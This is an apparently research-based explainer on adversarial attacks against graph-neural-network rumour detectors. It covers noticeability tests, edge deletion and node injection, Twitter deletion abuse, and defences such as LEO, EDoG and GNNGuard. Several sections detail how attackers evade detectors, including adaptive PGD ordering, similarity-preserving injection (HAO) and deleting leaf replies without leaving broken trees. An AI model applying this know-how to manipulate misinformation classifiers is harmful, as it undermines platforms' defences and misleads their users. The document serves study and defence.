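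Suppose a message contains only "flood", which has occurred with 4 other words, and "the", which has occurred with 1,000. The highest possible score is (1/4 + 1/1,000)/2, or 0.1255, so the threshold is half of that, about 0.063. The word "bridge", which has occurred with "flood" but not with "the", scores 0.125 and passes. The word "recipe", which has occurred only with "the", scores 0.0005 and fails, because co-occurring with such a common word adds little to the score.

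Without the test, Nettack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. With the test, most of the words it added were already common in the class. But the test treats a message as an unordered set of words, so a gibberish reply could pass. It also allows any word to be removed, because a removal creates no new combination of words, so removing "not" from a denial would always pass.

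### Whether the correct label stays the same

To check that an attack has left the correct answer unchanged, Gosch and colleagues compare the classifier under test with a reference classifier that stands in for the truth. An altered graph counts as adversarial for a node if three conditions hold:

1. Both classifiers agree on the node before the change.
2. The reference classifier gives the same answer after the change.
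3. The classifier under test gives a different one.

Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for real graphs, so the researchers generated synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of a link if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were in different classes. Each node's features came from one of two overlapping bell curves. Because the researchers knew these rules, they could compute each node's most probable class from all the available data, and no classifier can do better than this on average. They then linked newly added nodes to members of the other class and recorded how often the most probable class changed.

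| | Weak features | Strong features | Very strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy with links as well | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Class changes after 1 added link | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| After 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| After the node's degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses the budget from Nettack's main experiments. With weak features, this budget was enough to change the best possible answer for almost every node, so a model that changed its prediction was often right to do so. The researchers also found the opposite error, which they call over-robustness, where a model keeps its old prediction after the correct one has changed. In one setting with weak features, over-robustness accounted for 30.3% of a graph convolutional network's robustness as measured by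 a conventional test.

These percentages don't carry over directly to rumours, whose truth does not depend on who shares them. In the synthetic graphs, a node's links are evidence of its class, and the reference classifier outputs the class they favour. Still, if an attacker gives a false story exactly the audience of a true one, even the best classifier that uses only the audience will label it true. A better GNN would not fix that, so the defender would need another source of evidence.

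Keeping the label is also not the same as going unnoticed. A bot's thousand new followers may be easy to spot.

### How easily attackers get past these tests

Jo and colleagues evaded four common tests: Nettack's likelihood-ratio test and KS tests on degrees, clustering, and how closely nodes resemble their neighbours. They built an adaptive version of PGD for each measure. Each version first finds four times as many harmful links as the budget allows, ignoring noticeability. It then adds links from this set one at a time, always choosing the one that keeps the measure lowest.

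On Cora, with budgets from 4% to 20% of the original links, this cut the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack's effect on accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and it grew slightly when the measure was KS on clustering or the likelihood ratio. Cora apparently has so many harmful links to choose from that an attacker can discard three-quarters of them with almost no loss of effect.

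In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues added links from a fixed pool and recorded when each measure began to respond. Scores stayed near zero until the attacker had added about 5% to 12% of the original number of links, and none was significant at the 5% level before 10%. They attribute this to the use of statistics for the whole graph, and arithmetic supports their explanation. Their version of Cora has 2,708 nodes, so a significant KS result for degrees requires about 100 nodes to move past the same degree. Adding 10% more links adds 528 links, which have 1,056 ends. An attacker who spreads these ends evenly over eleven different degrees moves fewer than 100 nodes past any one of them.

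### HideNSeek and its edge scorer

Their replacement, HideNSeek, uses the model with which they also filtered out suspicious links, LEO (learnable edge scorer). LEO scores how likely each link is to be original, combining three components:

- a GNN that reads the attacked graph as it stands
- a second GNN that first infers a new set of links from the data, so that it depends less on links the attacker may have added
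- a direct measure of how similar the two linked nodes are.

LEO also learns how much weight to give each component for each pair of nodes.

Training LEO requires no examples of known attacks. LEO treats every link in the attacked graph as genuine and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as false, and learns to tell them apart. Some of the "genuine" examples are therefore attack links, about one in eleven at an attack rate of 10%. To reduce their effect, each round of training leaves out the links with the lowest current scores. The method relies on attack links looking more like random pairs than like the graph's other links.

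The final score is the AUROC, the probability that LEO rates a randomly chosen attack link as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one. A value of 0.5 means LEO does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. Lower link scores are more suspicious, so if four original links score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and two attack links score 0.5 and 0.2, the original link scores higher in seven of the eight pairs and the AUROC is 0.875. Because the AUROC compares pairs, it does not shrink just because attack links are rare.

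Jo and colleagues tested LEO against five attacks on six graphs, adding or changing 10% of the links. The attacks were random links, PGD, Structack, DICE, which deletes links within classes and adds links between them, and Metattack, which chooses the changes that most harm a model trained on the altered graph. Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML are citation networks. LastFMAsia is a friendship network of 7,624 users of a music service, with features based on the artists they like. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of linked Wikipedia pages. The table gives LEO's AUROC.

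| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | LastFMAsia | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| DICE | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.960 | 0.938 |
| PGD | 0.874 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.853 | 0.880 | 0.926 |
| Structack | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.968 | – |
| Metattack | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.856 | – | 0.963 | 0.970 |

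LEO beat or equalled eleven other edge-scoring methods in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and dataset. Two other combinations are missing because Structack could not make enough changes on Squirrel and Metattack ran out of memory on LastFMAsia.

LastFMAsia is the only social network in the set, and PGD was the hardest attack to detect there. A simple model based on the similarity of neighbours scored 0.896, ahead of LEO's 0.853. A model based on degrees scored 0.252, far below chance. It usually rated attack links as more genuine than real ones, so a defender relying on it would have deleted mostly friendships and kept the attack links.

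HideNSeek also responded to attacks that added only 2% more links, while the four older measures mostly stayed near zero. The same approach works for features. On Cora, a learned feature scorer detected altered features with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94, depending on the attack and its size, compared with 0.52 to 0.77 for Nettack's co-occurrence test.

### What HideNSeek leaves out

Unlike LEO, HideNSeek cannot run on a graph whose history is unknown, because computing its AUROC requires knowing which links the attacker added, and therefore having the original graph. Researchers can use HideNSeek to compare attacks, but a platform could use only LEO's ranking of suspicious links.

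The measure also counts only inserted links as attacks. It puts deleted links in the original group, so an attack that only deletes links has no attack links to rank and therefore no score. Half of DICE's changes are deletions, so its high values in the table describe only the links it inserts.

The evidence that HideNSeek is hard to evade is weaker than the evidence against the older measures. In the main comparison, the adaptive attacker could choose only the order in which to add a fixed set of PGD links, because generating new links for every budget took too long. On LastFMAsia, reordering helped the attacker 85% less against HideNSeek than against the KS test on degrees. An attacker who designed links to fool LEO from the start might do better. The two measures also use different scales. An unchanged graph has a KS score of 0, but a useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5, so an attacker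 who lowered the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.5 would hide the attack completely while reducing the score by only 44%.

Finally, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms, so a defender may not be able to act on individual ones. Suppose an attacker adds 106 links to Cora, increasing the number of links by 2%. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.9 might catch 80% of the added links while wrongly flagging 18% of the original ones. It would then flag 85 attack links and 950 genuine ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

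## Deleted edges and broken reply chains

HideNSeek does not score attacks that only delete links. In a reply tree, defenders often don't need a score, because they can detect a missing link by counting messages and edges. Every message except the source post replies to exactly one other message, so a tree of n messages has n − 1 edges and only one path between any two messages. Removing any edge therefore splits the tree. In the example, cutting s–r1 separates five messages from the other eight, whereas adding the reply n1 leaves a valid tree.

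Jin, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* that a defender would easily notice deleted or added edges, because deleting edges can break the reply chains and adding edges between existing messages may destroy the tree. They give this as a reason for attacking rumour detectors through injected replies.

### Checking a tree for missing links

The simplest check looks for orphans, which are messages other than the source post that have no parent. After the cut, r1 is an orphan, so the defender knows one end of the missing link. The other end must be one of the eight messages still connected to s. A reply is always newer than the message it answers, so timestamps shorten the list. Since most replies answer the source post directly, s is the best guess. The check works only if the program lists the conversation's messages separately from the links,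 since following links from s never reaches the orphan.

Platforms normally store the identifier of the parent message with each reply, so the defender often doesn't need to guess. If r1's record lists s as its parent and s is present, the link is missing only from the graph data and the defender can restore it. If a1's record lists r1 as its parent and r1 is absent, a whole message is missing. Parent identifiers also reveal when an attacker has moved a reply to a new parent in the graph data, a change that leaves the edge count correct.

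This check is weaker for reposts. *Modelling Social Context for Fake News Detection* (2022) explains that Twitter's API named the original tweet as the source of every retweet, even if the user had retweeted someone else's retweet. Researchers therefore sort the retweets by time and infer each one's immediate source, for instance by looking for an earlier sharer who mentioned the later sharer. If someone deletes a retweet in the middle of a chain, the procedure may attach the later ones elsewhere and produce a valid tree with the wrong shape.

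Defenders can also compare the tree with an older copy. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a system for detecting adversarial edges, does not give its defender the original graph because the task would then be trivial. But a copy only helps with messages that existed when it was made, so defenders would miss a reply that was posted and deleted between two copies.

*Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) measured how many deletions such comparisons miss. If an account has 500 tweets on Monday and 400 on Tuesday, it has deleted at least 100, but it may have deleted 150 and posted 50 new ones. The researchers compared estimates of this kind with Twitter's Compliance Firehose, a paid stream of notices that told developers which stored tweets to erase. Each notice gave the action, account, item and time. The accounts in the comparison had deleted 171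 tweets a day on average, while the estimate from tweet counts was 94. A log of deletions is therefore much better evidence than occasional copies, and a platform can keep its own.

### Removals that leave a valid tree

Most of these checks assume that the attacker removes a link but leaves the messages in place. An attacker who removes both can leave a smaller tree with no structural fault.

| Removed from the example tree | Messages | Edges | Parts | Doubt reaching s |
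|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.083 |
| Link s–r1 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Message r1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Message r8 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Message a2 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.063 |
| r1 and everything below it | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Removing r1 alone is even more conspicuous than cutting its link, because it orphans three replies. Removing a leaf, a message that nobody has answered, leaves a valid tree. In the four labelled datasets that Cui and Jia counted, unanswered direct replies alone make up between 57% and 73% of all replies, so most replies could be deleted without breaking a reply chain. Many of these deletions would achieve little, but removing a2, a leaf that expresses doubt, reduces the doubt at s by a quarter.

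A whole branch can also disappear without leaving broken reply links. This happens if all five authors delete their messages, or if the platform removes replies together with the message they answer. It also happens by accident when a data-collection program fails to load r1 and never reaches the replies below it. The remaining eight messages form an ordinary tree, and only an older copy, a log or a stored reply count would show that the discussion was once larger.

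### Why broken trees cause false alarms

Gaps are common even without an attack. People delete posts because of typos or regret, and they close their accounts or make them private. Platforms also remove posts that break their rules. In a sample of active Twitter users from 2015, *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (2022) found that 71% had deleted at least one tweet and that 11% of all tweets had been deleted. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) collected tweets within seconds of their creation and checked for them again each day. After ten days, 10.8% were no longer available.

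If answered direct replies disappear at that rate, independently of each other, about 35% of trees with 3.7 such replies, the average in Cui and Jia's Twitter15 data, would contain orphans after ten days. In the larger UTwitter collection, where the average is eight, the share would be about 60%. These figures are rough because tree sizes vary widely and a closed account can remove several messages at once. Even so, a defender who treated every broken tree as an attack would mostly be investigating ordinary users.

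Researchers who collect old conversations face the same problem. *Rumour Detection via News Propagation Dynamics and User Representation Learning* (2019) reports that about 13.8% of the tweets in a published Twitter rumour dataset were missing when it was downloaded again. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) cites a finding that 80% of tweets survive on average when researchers collect such datasets again, and as few as 65% after four years. It also cites an argument that the surviving text is still largely representative of the original. This is less reassuring for reply trees, because losing r1 removes only one of the example's 13 messages but four of its 12 links.

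The gaps may also be more common in false stories. *Fake news propagate differently from real news even at early stages* (2018) reports that users had often deleted tweets about particular fake stories, which split the retweet networks the researchers were collecting. A check for broken trees could therefore most often flag rumours that nobody had attacked. A rumour detector might also learn to treat the gaps as a sign of a rumour.

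*Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022) excluded incomplete reply trees and could not determine whether a missing reply had been deleted by its author, hidden by the author of the source post, or lost for some other reason. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of behaviour, which still had 79,799 conversations. A platform shouldn't do the same, because an attacker could then exempt a rumour from classification by breaking its reply tree once. It should instead look up the reason for each gap. The Compliance Firehose, for example, also reported when an account became private, so a defender with full access could separate many innocent gaps from suspicious ones.

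### Who can delete what

Users can delete their own posts and shares and stop following other accounts, but they can't delete someone else's reply. In the example, only the author of r1 can delete it, and only the author of a2 can take back the doubt expressed there. The author of s can hide replies to it if the platform allows this, as Twitter does. An attacker can also take over an account and delete its messages, or report a message and hope that moderators remove it, but neither method lets the attacker freely choose which links to remove.

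Published attacks on social graphs often leave out deletion for this reason. *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats posting, reposting, following and commenting as added edges, and lets the attacker add them only between accounts and messages the attacker controls. Xu and colleagues give an example from citation networks, where authors can cite any paper but can't remove other people's citations of their work. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, note that platforms may keep deleted items on record. Deletion doesn't affect a detector that reads that record.

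### Deletion abuse on Twitter

Most of the deletion abuse that researchers have measured on real platforms involves accounts removing their own activity. Torres-Lugo and colleagues analysed about 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts over 30 days in April and May 2021. To leave out most ordinary users, they counted an account only on days when it deleted at least ten tweets. Even then, the median was just 16 deletions a day, and 68% of the accounts appeared on only one day.

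Researchers found two kinds of abuse, one of which was exceeding Twitter's limit of 2,400 tweets a day. Accounts seem to have done this by deleting tweets to make room for more. The researchers identified 1,715 accounts that appeared to exceed the limit at least once, though some of these cases may come from outdated tweet counts, and at least one account, Amazon's help account, may have had permission. The 120 accounts that exceeded the limit more than once are stronger evidence of abuse, and some of them posted over 26,000 tweets in a day.

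The other kind involved networks of accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked the same tweets before someone deleted them, probably to influence Twitter's ranking. The researchers looked for connected groups of ten or more accounts that had each unliked a single tweet at least five times. By September 2021, Twitter had suspended 20.1% of the 1,884 accounts in these groups, but only 13 of the 1,715 that had exceeded the posting limit.

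Deletion can also hide how a topic became popular. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes groups of accounts that post a slogan at about the same time and delete the posts within minutes. Twitter's trending algorithm did not check whether posts still existed, so the slogan could trend after they were deleted. The paper reports more than 19,000 fake trends and over 108,000 participating accounts, including compromised accounts that their real owners were still using.

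The attacks were still going on in 2023, when *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) raised the totals to about 29,000 trends and 212,000 bots. Twitter had removed the bots in several large purges, but their operators quickly replaced them. At least five academic studies had attributed one fake trend, an anti-Syrian slogan, to genuine users because the researchers could not collect the deleted posts that started it.

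Deletion times made the same attacks easy to recognise. On 19 May 2022, 1,666 of the bots that Elmas was tracking deleted their tweets within a single minute. A detector with two rules identified 98.9% of the fake trends in a test set with no false alarms. The first rule required at least four tweets in a 1% sample of Twitter to match the bots' style of random dictionary words followed by the slogan. The second required more than 45% of these tweets to have been deleted. Bots that wrote sensible sentences would get past the first rule, but they would still have to delete their posts quickly to hide them.

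In these cases, the attackers add content and later remove it, so a defender needs deletion times, which a graph of the surviving posts does not contain. None of the attackers cuts a link between other people's messages to mislead a GNN, so these cases do not show how common that attack is.

### Searching a follower graph for deleted links

A follower graph has no fixed number of edges. If one account stops following another, the change leaves no orphan and no identifier that points to something missing. Without an older copy or a log, the defender can only search the unlinked pairs of accounts for those that used to be linked.

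The Cora dataset has 2,708 nodes and 5,278 edges. If an attacker deletes 1% of the edges, a detector has to find 53 missing links among about 3.66 million unlinked pairs, or roughly one in 69,000. If the attacker instead adds 53 links, the detector has to find them among 5,331 links, or about one in 100. The gap widens as a network grows because the number of pairs increases with the square of the number of nodes, reaching about 500 billion for a million accounts.

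The remaining method is link prediction. As in LEO, a model learns to give linked pairs high scores and unlinked ones low scores. Xu and colleagues use it to find added links, which should score low because they don't fit the rest of the graph. To find deleted links, the defender would look for high scores among the unlinked pairs, which far outnumber the existing links that LEO ranks. Xu and colleagues test only additions, although they suggest that analysing the inverse graph, in which every unlinked pair becomes linked, could help with deletions.

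After a small attack on a graph, a high score on the usual measures of link prediction can be weak evidence of how well a model would find the deleted links. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models trained on an attacked graph could tell the original graph's links from its unlinked pairs. On a Facebook network with 4,039 users, most methods had an AUROC close to 1 over a wide range of random attacks. But the original links in the test included all those that survived the attack, which the models had already seen in training. After a small attack, these surviving links far outnumber the deleted ones.

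False alarms are also a much bigger problem for deleted links than for added ones. A model that recognises 80% of Cora's deleted links and wrongly flags 1% of the other unlinked pairs would find 42 deleted links and raise about 36,600 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 860 would be correct. Knowing the target node helps a great deal, because a single Cora node forms at most 2,707 pairs.

A more basic limit is that a link predictor estimates which links are plausible, and many plausible links never existed. Two people may share interests and a dozen friends without following each other. Harmful deletions often remove links between similar nodes, which a predictor should score highly, but many unlinked pairs are also similar. In Cora, which has only seven classes, more than half a million unlinked pairs belong to the same class. Each deletion also removes evidence the predictor needs.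 If an account loses nearly all its links, the model has little to use except the account's features.

### Do deletions or insertions do more damage?

In most published comparisons, adding edges does more damage than deleting the same number. Xu and colleagues found that additions succeeded more often than deletions. *GUARD* (2022) cites a study that tried every possible single-edge change and found insertions significantly more successful. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) added only 6% more edges to PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, and lowered classification performance by more than 23%. The model withstood deletions better.

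*ATEX-CF* (2026) explains the difference with a simple model in which each neighbour adds a fixed amount to a node's score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_u$$

The node keeps its class as long as the score is positive. If it has five neighbours that each contribute 1, deleting four of them leaves a score of 1, so the class doesn't change. Adding three neighbours from another class that each contribute −2 instead lowers the score to −1 and changes the class. Insertion takes fewer changes here because it can add evidence against the current class, whereas deletion can only remove support. This argument depends on suitable neighbours being available for the attacker to add, and on support being spread over the existing ones.

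Deletions can do more damage than additions when an attack is large. Mara and colleagues tested 14 ways of poisoning a graph against nine methods that turn nodes into lists of numbers for a classifier. On the Citeseer and Cora citation networks, additions did more damage up to about 20% of the original edges, and deletions did more beyond that. This makes sense, because a graph that has lost 90% of its edges retains much less information than one with 90% more edges, even if all the new ones are false. When the attack changed 20% of the edges, rewiring, which replaces one edge with another, did more damage than either.

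Most of the deletion attacks also had to leave the graph connected. Removing this rule lowered the average classification score (F1, where 1 is perfect) from 0.651 to 0.612 after random deletions, and from 0.637 to 0.606 after deletions aimed at well-connected nodes. The effect is modest, since scores varied far more between methods and networks. But deleting any link in a reply tree disconnects it, so an attacker who followed the rule could not delete any links.

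*GUARD* gives another reason to worry less about deletion, since removing all of a node's links at worst turns a graph convolutional network into a model that doesn't use the graph. In a citation network, that model can still use each paper's own text. A rumour detector could lose much more, because replies supply much of its evidence. If it collects messages by following links from the source post, deleting those links would leave it with only that post.

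In the example tree, where the evidence sits in one branch, deleting s–r1 removes all the doubt that reaches s. Injecting neutral direct replies only dilutes the doubt, so it takes eight of them to halve it and no number brings it to zero. The example probably understates what injection can do, since its single feature records only doubt. A real detector may also register replies that openly support the rumour, and these could offset the doubt as well as dilute it.

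## Inserted edges and nodes that differ from their neighbours

An added link or account remains in the data, unlike a deleted link, so a defender can look for it by comparing the nodes at the two ends of each link. In a network with strong homophily, linked nodes usually resemble each other. To change a node's predicted class, an attacker usually has to connect it to a node typical of another class, which can create a link between two very different nodes.

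Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* why this comparison works so well against ordinary node injection, and show how an attacker can get around it.

### Measuring how similar neighbours are

A common measure of similarity between two lists of features is the cosine, which ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (same proportions):

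$$\text{sim}(X_u, X_v) = \frac{X_u \cdot X_v}{\|X_u\|\,\|X_v\|}$$

Chen and colleagues define the homophily of a node $u$ as the similarity between its own features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}\, X_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of links that node $j$ has, so a neighbour with many links counts for less, as it does in a graph convolutional network. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_u}$ scales the whole sum, so it doesn't affect the cosine. Many other definitions of homophily count neighbours with the same label, but this one uses features because neither an attacker nor a defender knows all the labels.

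To apply the formula to the example tree, we give each message the features (0, 1) if it expresses doubt and (1, 0) if it does not. Reply r1 has four neighbours: s with eight links, a1 with two, and a2 and a3 with one each. Without the common factor, their weighted sum is (1/√8 + 1, 1/√2 + 1), or about (1.35, 1.71). The cosine between this sum and r1's features is 0.62, because two of the three replies to r1 disagree with it. The source post has a homophily of 1, since none of its direct replies expresses doubt.

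The same cosine can score a single link, and a defender needs such scores to decide which links to remove. The link r1–a1 scores 0 and r1–a3 scores 1. Chen and colleagues mostly use the node score because it accounts for degrees and so more closely matches what a GNN aggregates.

### Scoring links by structure

Defenders can also look for links that don't fit the structure of the graph. Xu and colleagues' EDoG system gives every link in the altered graph a suspicion score, without information about the attack method or the target. The defender can then remove links above some threshold or inspect the most suspicious ones first. EDoG combines three methods because one that detects a single false link may fail when there are hundreds.

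Link prediction works best if the attacker has added only a few links, because a model trained on the altered graph then learns almost the same patterns as one trained on the original. EDoG uses link prediction scores as a coarse filter. It then samples many small subgraphs from the data and trains a generative model on them, so that the model learns to produce similar graphs. EDoG uses what the model has learned to identify links that don't fit.

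Sampling subgraphs keeps most training examples clean when few links are false. If a share $p$ of all links is false, a subgraph with $k$ links has at most a $kp$ chance of containing a false one. If an attacker adds one link to the 5,278 in Cora, a subgraph of 50 links has less than a 1% chance of containing it. This protection disappears in large attacks. The largest attack that Xu and colleagues consider adds 5% more links, which would be about 264 on Cora. If the 50 links were drawn independently, about 91% of the subgraphs would then contain at least one false link.

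For larger attacks, EDoG adds outlier detection to find links with unusual structural properties. Some attacks let the attacker add as many links as the target already has, so a well-connected target can gain many and become conspicuous. Outlier detection alone reached an AUROC above 0.9 for targets with more than ten links. The full system scored above 0.8 against four attacks without information about the attack type, and about 0.85 with it. The test data included Cora, Citeseer, synthetic graphs and a company's private graph of transaction rules.

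An attacker who adds very few links to avoid outlier detection leaves the sampled subgraphs clean, which helps the generative model. Xu and colleagues report that even an attacker who knew the whole system rarely succeeded. But all four attacks add links between existing nodes. A newly injected account with a single link has little structure for a link predictor to use, so the defender has to rely more on the account's features.

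### Filtering links during aggregation

A model can ignore suspicious links while it aggregates, instead of removing them before classification. GNNGuard, which Xiang Zhang and Marinka Zitnik introduced in 2020, is a well-known defence of this kind. Chen and colleagues use both GNNGuard and their own faster version, which compares only linked nodes rather than every pair, as the original code does.

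In each round, the faster version computes the cosine between a node's current list of numbers and each neighbour's list. It drops neighbours at or below a threshold and weights the rest by similarity. Suppose an account has four neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. The defence ignores the last neighbour and gives the others 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the neighbours' weight. A final normalisation then also includes the account's own list. A second defence by Chen and colleagues, the Robust Graph Attention Network (RGAT), gives equal weight to all neighbours that pass the threshold. It also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between rounds so that extreme values have less effect.

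A defence like this can go wrong in a reply tree. With the two features above, GNNGuard would cut r1–a1 and r1–a2, because a reply that expresses doubt has nothing in common with the message it answers. The doubt would then never reach s, just as if an attacker had deleted s–r1. The injected reply n1, which expresses no doubt, would pass with a perfect score. Real text features are less extreme, since people who dispute a claim usually repeat some of its words. Even so, filtering out dissimilar neighbours seems better suited to a network of friends than to a thread where people argue.

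### Why injection can do more damage than adding links

Chen and colleagues first compare two attacks on an undefended model. One changes the links or features of existing nodes, while the other injects new nodes. According to their Theorem 1, injection can do at least as much damage with an equal or smaller budget. They assume that both attacks are optimal, that the budgets are small relative to the graph, that every node has at least one link, and that the GNN is linearised, meaning it has no non-linear steps.

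The proof converts each added link into an injected node. Suppose the first attacker links the target $u$ to a node $v$ from another class. The second attacker can inject a node $w$, link it to both $u$ and $v$, and choose its features so that $u$ receives exactly what it would have received from $v$. For a GNN with one round of aggregation, the required features are

$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v + 1}}\; X_v$$

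where $d_v$ is one more than $v$'s original number of links, because the GNN also links each node to itself. If $v$ had 11 links, $d_v$ is 12 and the factor is 0.48, so the new node is a copy of $v$ at about half strength. Half strength is enough because $w$ has few links and therefore counts for more in the aggregation. The attacker could then raise the features to full strength and roughly double the effect on $u$, or replace them with more harmful values. An attacker who only adds links can't do this, because $v$'s features are fixed.

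The comparison of budgets favours injection because it counts one new node as one new link, although each new node in this construction brings two links and its own features. In the main experiment on Cora, each new node may have up to 20 links. The construction doesn't work in a reply tree, because a new message can answer only one other message. An injected reply can still influence the message it answers, but the proof for added links doesn't cover that case.

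### Why the extra damage makes injection easier to detect

To do more damage, the attacker adjusts the new node's features with PGD, the same method used to choose links in the earlier comparisons. Each step uses the gradients of a stand-in model to move the features further from those typical of the target's class.

Suppose, for example, that there are three classes, and every node has the features (1, −0.5, −0.5) in the first class, (−0.5, 1, −0.5) in the second and (−0.5, −0.5, 1) in the third. Any two nodes from different classes then have a cosine similarity of −0.5. If the target is in the first class and the injected node starts as a copy of one in the second, their similarity is therefore −0.5. The attacker then makes the first feature as low and the other two as high as the range of values in the data allows, which gives (−0.5, 1, 1). This reduces the similarity to −0.82, lower than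 for any pair of genuine nodes.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the similarity never rises during these steps. They saw the same effect on real graphs, where injection created a separate group of nodes with unusually low homophily, while changes to existing links shifted the distribution only slightly.

Theorem 2 shows that a defender can use this difference to remove the advantage from Theorem 1. The defender finds the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the original graph and removes every link whose similarity is at or below that value. Injection then does no more damage than the link additions from which the attacker derived it.

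In the three-class example, a defender who removed only links below −0.5 would cut off the injected node but keep a false link between existing nodes. The rule in the theorem also removes links at exactly −0.5. If the original graph contains any link between classes, the rule removes both kinds of false link and the attacks tie, which the theorem allows.

Chen and colleagues show that an attacker who injects a single node must make it more dissimilar if the target has many links, closely resembles its neighbours, or is easy to classify from its own features. On a social platform, a new account with a few varied contacts would therefore be among the hardest to protect with a similarity threshold.

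### What the second theorem assumes

Theorem 2 depends on several assumptions that real social graphs don't satisfy. Like Theorem 1, it assumes a linearised GNN. Actual detectors have non-linear steps, so the evidence that the result applies to them comes from experiments rather than the proof.

The theorem also assumes that a node's features depend only on its class, so all nodes in a class have identical features. A classifier wouldn't need links in such a graph, because it could infer the class from the features alone. In real data, two genuine accounts in the same class can be very different, and a harmful account can resemble its target. Any similarity threshold will then either miss some attacks or cut genuine links.

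Another assumption is that the attack being converted only adds links. Chen and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to deletions and feature changes, but they work out the details mainly for additions.

The defender must also know the lowest similarity among the original links. This is plausible for evasion, where the training graph predates the attack. In a poisoning attack, a single very dissimilar false link in the training data would lower the threshold. A very dissimilar genuine link would also lower it, so a defender would probably set a higher threshold and accept losing some genuine links.

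The assumption that matters most is about the attacker's behaviour. In the proof, Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

1. The links from both attacks fall below the threshold.
2. Only the injected node's links do.
3. Neither attack's links do.

They dismiss the third case as "unlikely to happen", because the attacker could keep changing the features to do more damage. This reasoning applies to an attacker who wants maximum damage and ignores the defence. An attacker who knows about the threshold would stop before reaching it, and the theorem does not protect against that.

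### An attack that preserves similarity

Chen and colleagues then design such an attacker. Their method, the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO), adds a second goal to the attack. In addition to causing errors, the injected nodes must resemble their neighbours:

$$\min_{G'} \; L_{\text{atk}}(G') - \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{atk}}|} \sum_{u \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u$$

$G'$ is the attacked graph, $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $L_{\text{atk}}$ is lower when the attack does more damage. The second term is the average homophily of the injected nodes. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much damage the attacker gives up for similarity, and with $\lambda = 0$ the attack is ordinary injection.

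Theorem 3 states that, under the assumptions of Theorem 2, an attack that also tries to keep linked nodes similar does at least as much damage as one that doesn't, when the defender removes dissimilar links. Doing damage and preserving similarity push the node features in opposite directions, and the attacker stops where the two goals balance, before the similarity has collapsed. The defender then removes fewer of the injected links.

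The theorem covers only a defender who checks one property of the graph, so it doesn't show that the attack is hard to detect by other means. Chen and colleagues say that they use homophily-based defences as the examiner, so an attack roughly counts as unnoticeable if it gets past those defences. Such an attack could still be obvious from account ages or posting times.

### Results against homophily-based defences

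The experiments covered 38 defence models and six graphs. All the attacks were evasion attacks, developed on a surrogate model because the attacker could not see the target model. The table gives the accuracy of the best homophily-based defence in each condition on the four graphs where every test node was a target. Both attacks in the table used PGD to set the features. The second column gives the average homophily of the original graph, and the last gives the accuracy of a model that ignores links.

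| Graph | Average homophily | No attack | Standard injection | Similarity-preserving injection | Model without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.59 | 85.74% | 83.08% | 52.60% | 61.75% |
| Citeseer | 0.90 | 74.85% | 74.70% | 69.05% | 65.55% |
| Computers | 0.31 | 93.17% | 84.91% | 79.33% | 84.14% |
| Arxiv | 0.86 | 70.77% | 68.18% | 55.38% | 52.49% |

Computers is a network of products that customers buy together, and Arxiv is another citation network. On Cora, standard injection lowered the defended model's accuracy by less than three percentage points, while the similarity-preserving attack lowered it by more than 33. After the similarity-preserving attack, the defended model did worse than one that ignores links on both Cora and Computers. With the most effective way of placing the injected nodes, it did worse on all four graphs, and the best accuracy on Cora fell to 42.18%.

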